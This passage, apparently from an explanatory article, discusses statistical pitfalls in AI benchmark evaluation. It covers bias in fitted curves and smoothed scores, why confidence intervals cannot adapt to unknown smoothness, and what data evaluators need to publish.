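Checking what a fitted model leaves unexplained would have been just as misleading. In another simulation with a true effect of 0.5, a model fitted without that effect underpredicted newer AI models' performance on hard problems by an average of only 0.016. The fit had absorbed almost the whole effect by raising the newer models' estimated abilities and changing the estimated difficulties and slopes of the hard problems. The confidence interval was still narrow because the error is systematic.

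The simulation has to resemble the real evaluation. An early version used the true abilities instead of estimating them again, and its bias had the opposite sign. Another check gave the older models credit for a hard problem if any of their ten attempts succeeded. When the simulation treated attempts as independent, the success rate was 19.6%, compared with 7.0% in the real evaluation, because a model that fails a problem once usually fails it again. The researchers replaced that simulation with one that used correlated attempts, and the estimated effect in this check fell from 1.7 to 0.57.

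The same approach would work for METR's horizons. An evaluator could simulate a model with a known 12-hour horizon on the real tasks, fit the curve and compare the estimated horizon with 12 hours. With the old penalty in the code, the estimates for strong models would have been longer than their simulated horizons. The simulation should also draw data from curves of other shapes, since data drawn from the same kind of curve that is being fitted can't show that its shape is wrong.

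### Errors that every run shares

All these checks rely on the raw results being unbiased. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, but a faulty grader rejects some correct answers and lowers the raw score to 76%. If the evaluator shrinks this toward a target of 90% with w = 0.8, the smoothed score is 78.8%. Compared with the raw score, it looks 2.8 points too high, but it is actually 1.2 points too low. More runs with the same grader would repeat the error. To find it, someone has to independently regrade a random sample of the answers.

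The data alone also cannot show that the tasks were poorly chosen. If a benchmark contains only tasks that a program can mark, no analysis of its results shows how well the model does work that needs human judgement.

Sometimes the data do not contain the needed comparison. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat their study on five mathematics contests from 2025, but each contest had results for at most two models from before September 2024. The fit still produced an estimate. It was close to zero, but with so few earlier models, that is not evidence that the effect is absent. METR's data have a similar gap because developers run newer agents with newer supporting software, so we cannot tell from the results whether the model or the software improved.

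There are no raw scores to check a curve against past the hardest task. If a benchmark's longest task takes 30 hours, a curve that falls steeply after 30 hours and one that flattens out can fit every result equally well, but their predictions for 100-hour tasks may be very different.

### Why intervals cannot adapt to every curve

Even within the range of the data, an evaluator can learn only a limited amount about bias. To estimate a curve at one point, the evaluator averages noisy results from nearby, and the bias depends on how much the curve changes there. *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Low, 1997) proves that an evaluator generally cannot use the data to report a narrow interval when the curve is smooth and a wide one when it is rough. If a 95% interval must hold for every curve up to a stated limit of roughness, it must be about as wide on average as the roughest of those curves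 require, even when the true curve is very smooth.

The estimate itself can adapt, so a method may come close to the smallest possible error on both smooth and rough curves. But in Low's words, "it may be impossible to make a data dependent claim" about how well the method has done. *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) extended the result to calculate how much adaptation is possible in a given problem.

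For example, if each checkpoint's score has noise of 1 point, the average of the last five has a standard error of 0.45 points, and the usual 95% interval is ±0.88. If the true score is rising by 0.2 points per checkpoint, the average is 0.4 points below the latest checkpoint's true score, and the interval contains that score only 85% of the time. An evaluator who assumes that the score changes by at most 0.2 points per checkpoint can restore 95% coverage by widening the interval to ±1.14. But if the score is rising by 0.5 points per checkpoint, the wider interval contains it only 62% of the time. The slope estimated from five checkpoints has a standard error of 0.32 points per checkpoint, so the evaluator can hardly tell from the data whether the score is rising by 0.2 or 0.5.

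*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) shows that the evaluator has to state the limit in advance rather than estimate it from the results. Methods that estimate it either fail to improve on the worst-case interval or, for some curves, produce intervals that contain the true value less often than their stated rate. The potential gain is also small, because when the limit is on how steep the curve can be, even the interval designed to be shortest for a perfectly flat curve is only about 4% shorter than the standard worst-case one. The paper also points out that any rule for how much to smooth implies a limit on steepness beyond which its intervals fail, whether or not the evaluator states it.

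Stronger assumptions, such as that success never rises with task length, can make adaptation possible. Under that assumption, the average success rate on tasks of 5 to 10 hours is an upper bound for the rate at 10 hours, and the average on tasks of 10 to 20 hours is a lower bound. The evaluator still has to allow for noise in the two averages, but doesn't have to assume a limit on how steeply success falls with length. Low notes that intervals for curves that only rise or only fall can adapt to unknown smoothness in some cases. Errors in the human times would weaken the bounds by putting tasks in the wrong order. There is also no lower bound at the end of the suite, because it would have to come from longer tasks.

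Another assumption, self-similarity, is that the curve is about as rough at small scales, where noise hides its shape, as at large scales, where the evaluator can see it. This rules out curves that look smooth in the data but are not, which Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, calls "deceptive". Bull proves that for intervals covering a whole curve, an assumption of this kind is sufficient and necessary, and that curves that satisfy it are typical in a mathematical sense. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, develop a weaker local version for intervals whose width varies along the curve.

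But the analyst still has to choose a number for how similar the two scales must be. Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, shows that this number can't be estimated from the data either, and that a cautious choice widens the intervals at any sample size. For curves with limited steepness, making the assumption ten times weaker roughly doubles the width. Bull suggests setting the number from knowledge of the field or by convention, like the 95% in a confidence interval.

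An evaluator can also use average coverage, which gives no guarantee for any particular point, or assume a specific formula such as METR's S-shaped curve, in which case the accuracy of the intervals depends on how well the formula fits. Reporting the answer under several assumptions is often the most transparent option. Meng and colleagues could not estimate the slope for hard problems and the effect of newer models together, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. They instead fixed the slope at 0.55, 0.83 and 1.00 times that of the other problems and got effects of 1.35, 0.74 and 0.40. They also reported that the effect would be zero at about 1.22 times, so readers can judge whether so steep a slope is plausible.

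### What evaluators need to publish

Outsiders can test a smoothed score only if the evaluator publishes the raw score, or at least the target and the retained weight. With the last two, they can recover the raw score:

raw score = target + (smoothed score − target) / w

If a smoothed score is 82%, the target is 50% and w = 0.8, the raw score must have been 90%. Rounding can make this calculation useless when shrinkage is strong. With w = 0.05, a smoothed score rounded to the nearest point determines the raw score only to within 10 points either way, so publishing the raw score is safer.

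To estimate the noise, outsiders also need the result of every run on every item, though the numbers of passes and attempts per item are enough to calculate the moments. Meng and colleagues released both counts for every model and problem, along with difficulty labels and release dates. Timestamps for individual runs would also show whether failures cluster in one session. If the items must stay secret, anonymous labels work just as well if they show which items belong to the same family.

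When the smoothing is part of a fitted curve, a single target and weight can't describe it, so the evaluator should publish the code, including any penalties and priors, and state which settings were fixed in advance and which were tuned on the results. Outsiders can then refit the curve without the penalty or test the method on data with a known effect added. To check the grading, they also need the model's answers, or at least a random sample that someone independent can regrade.
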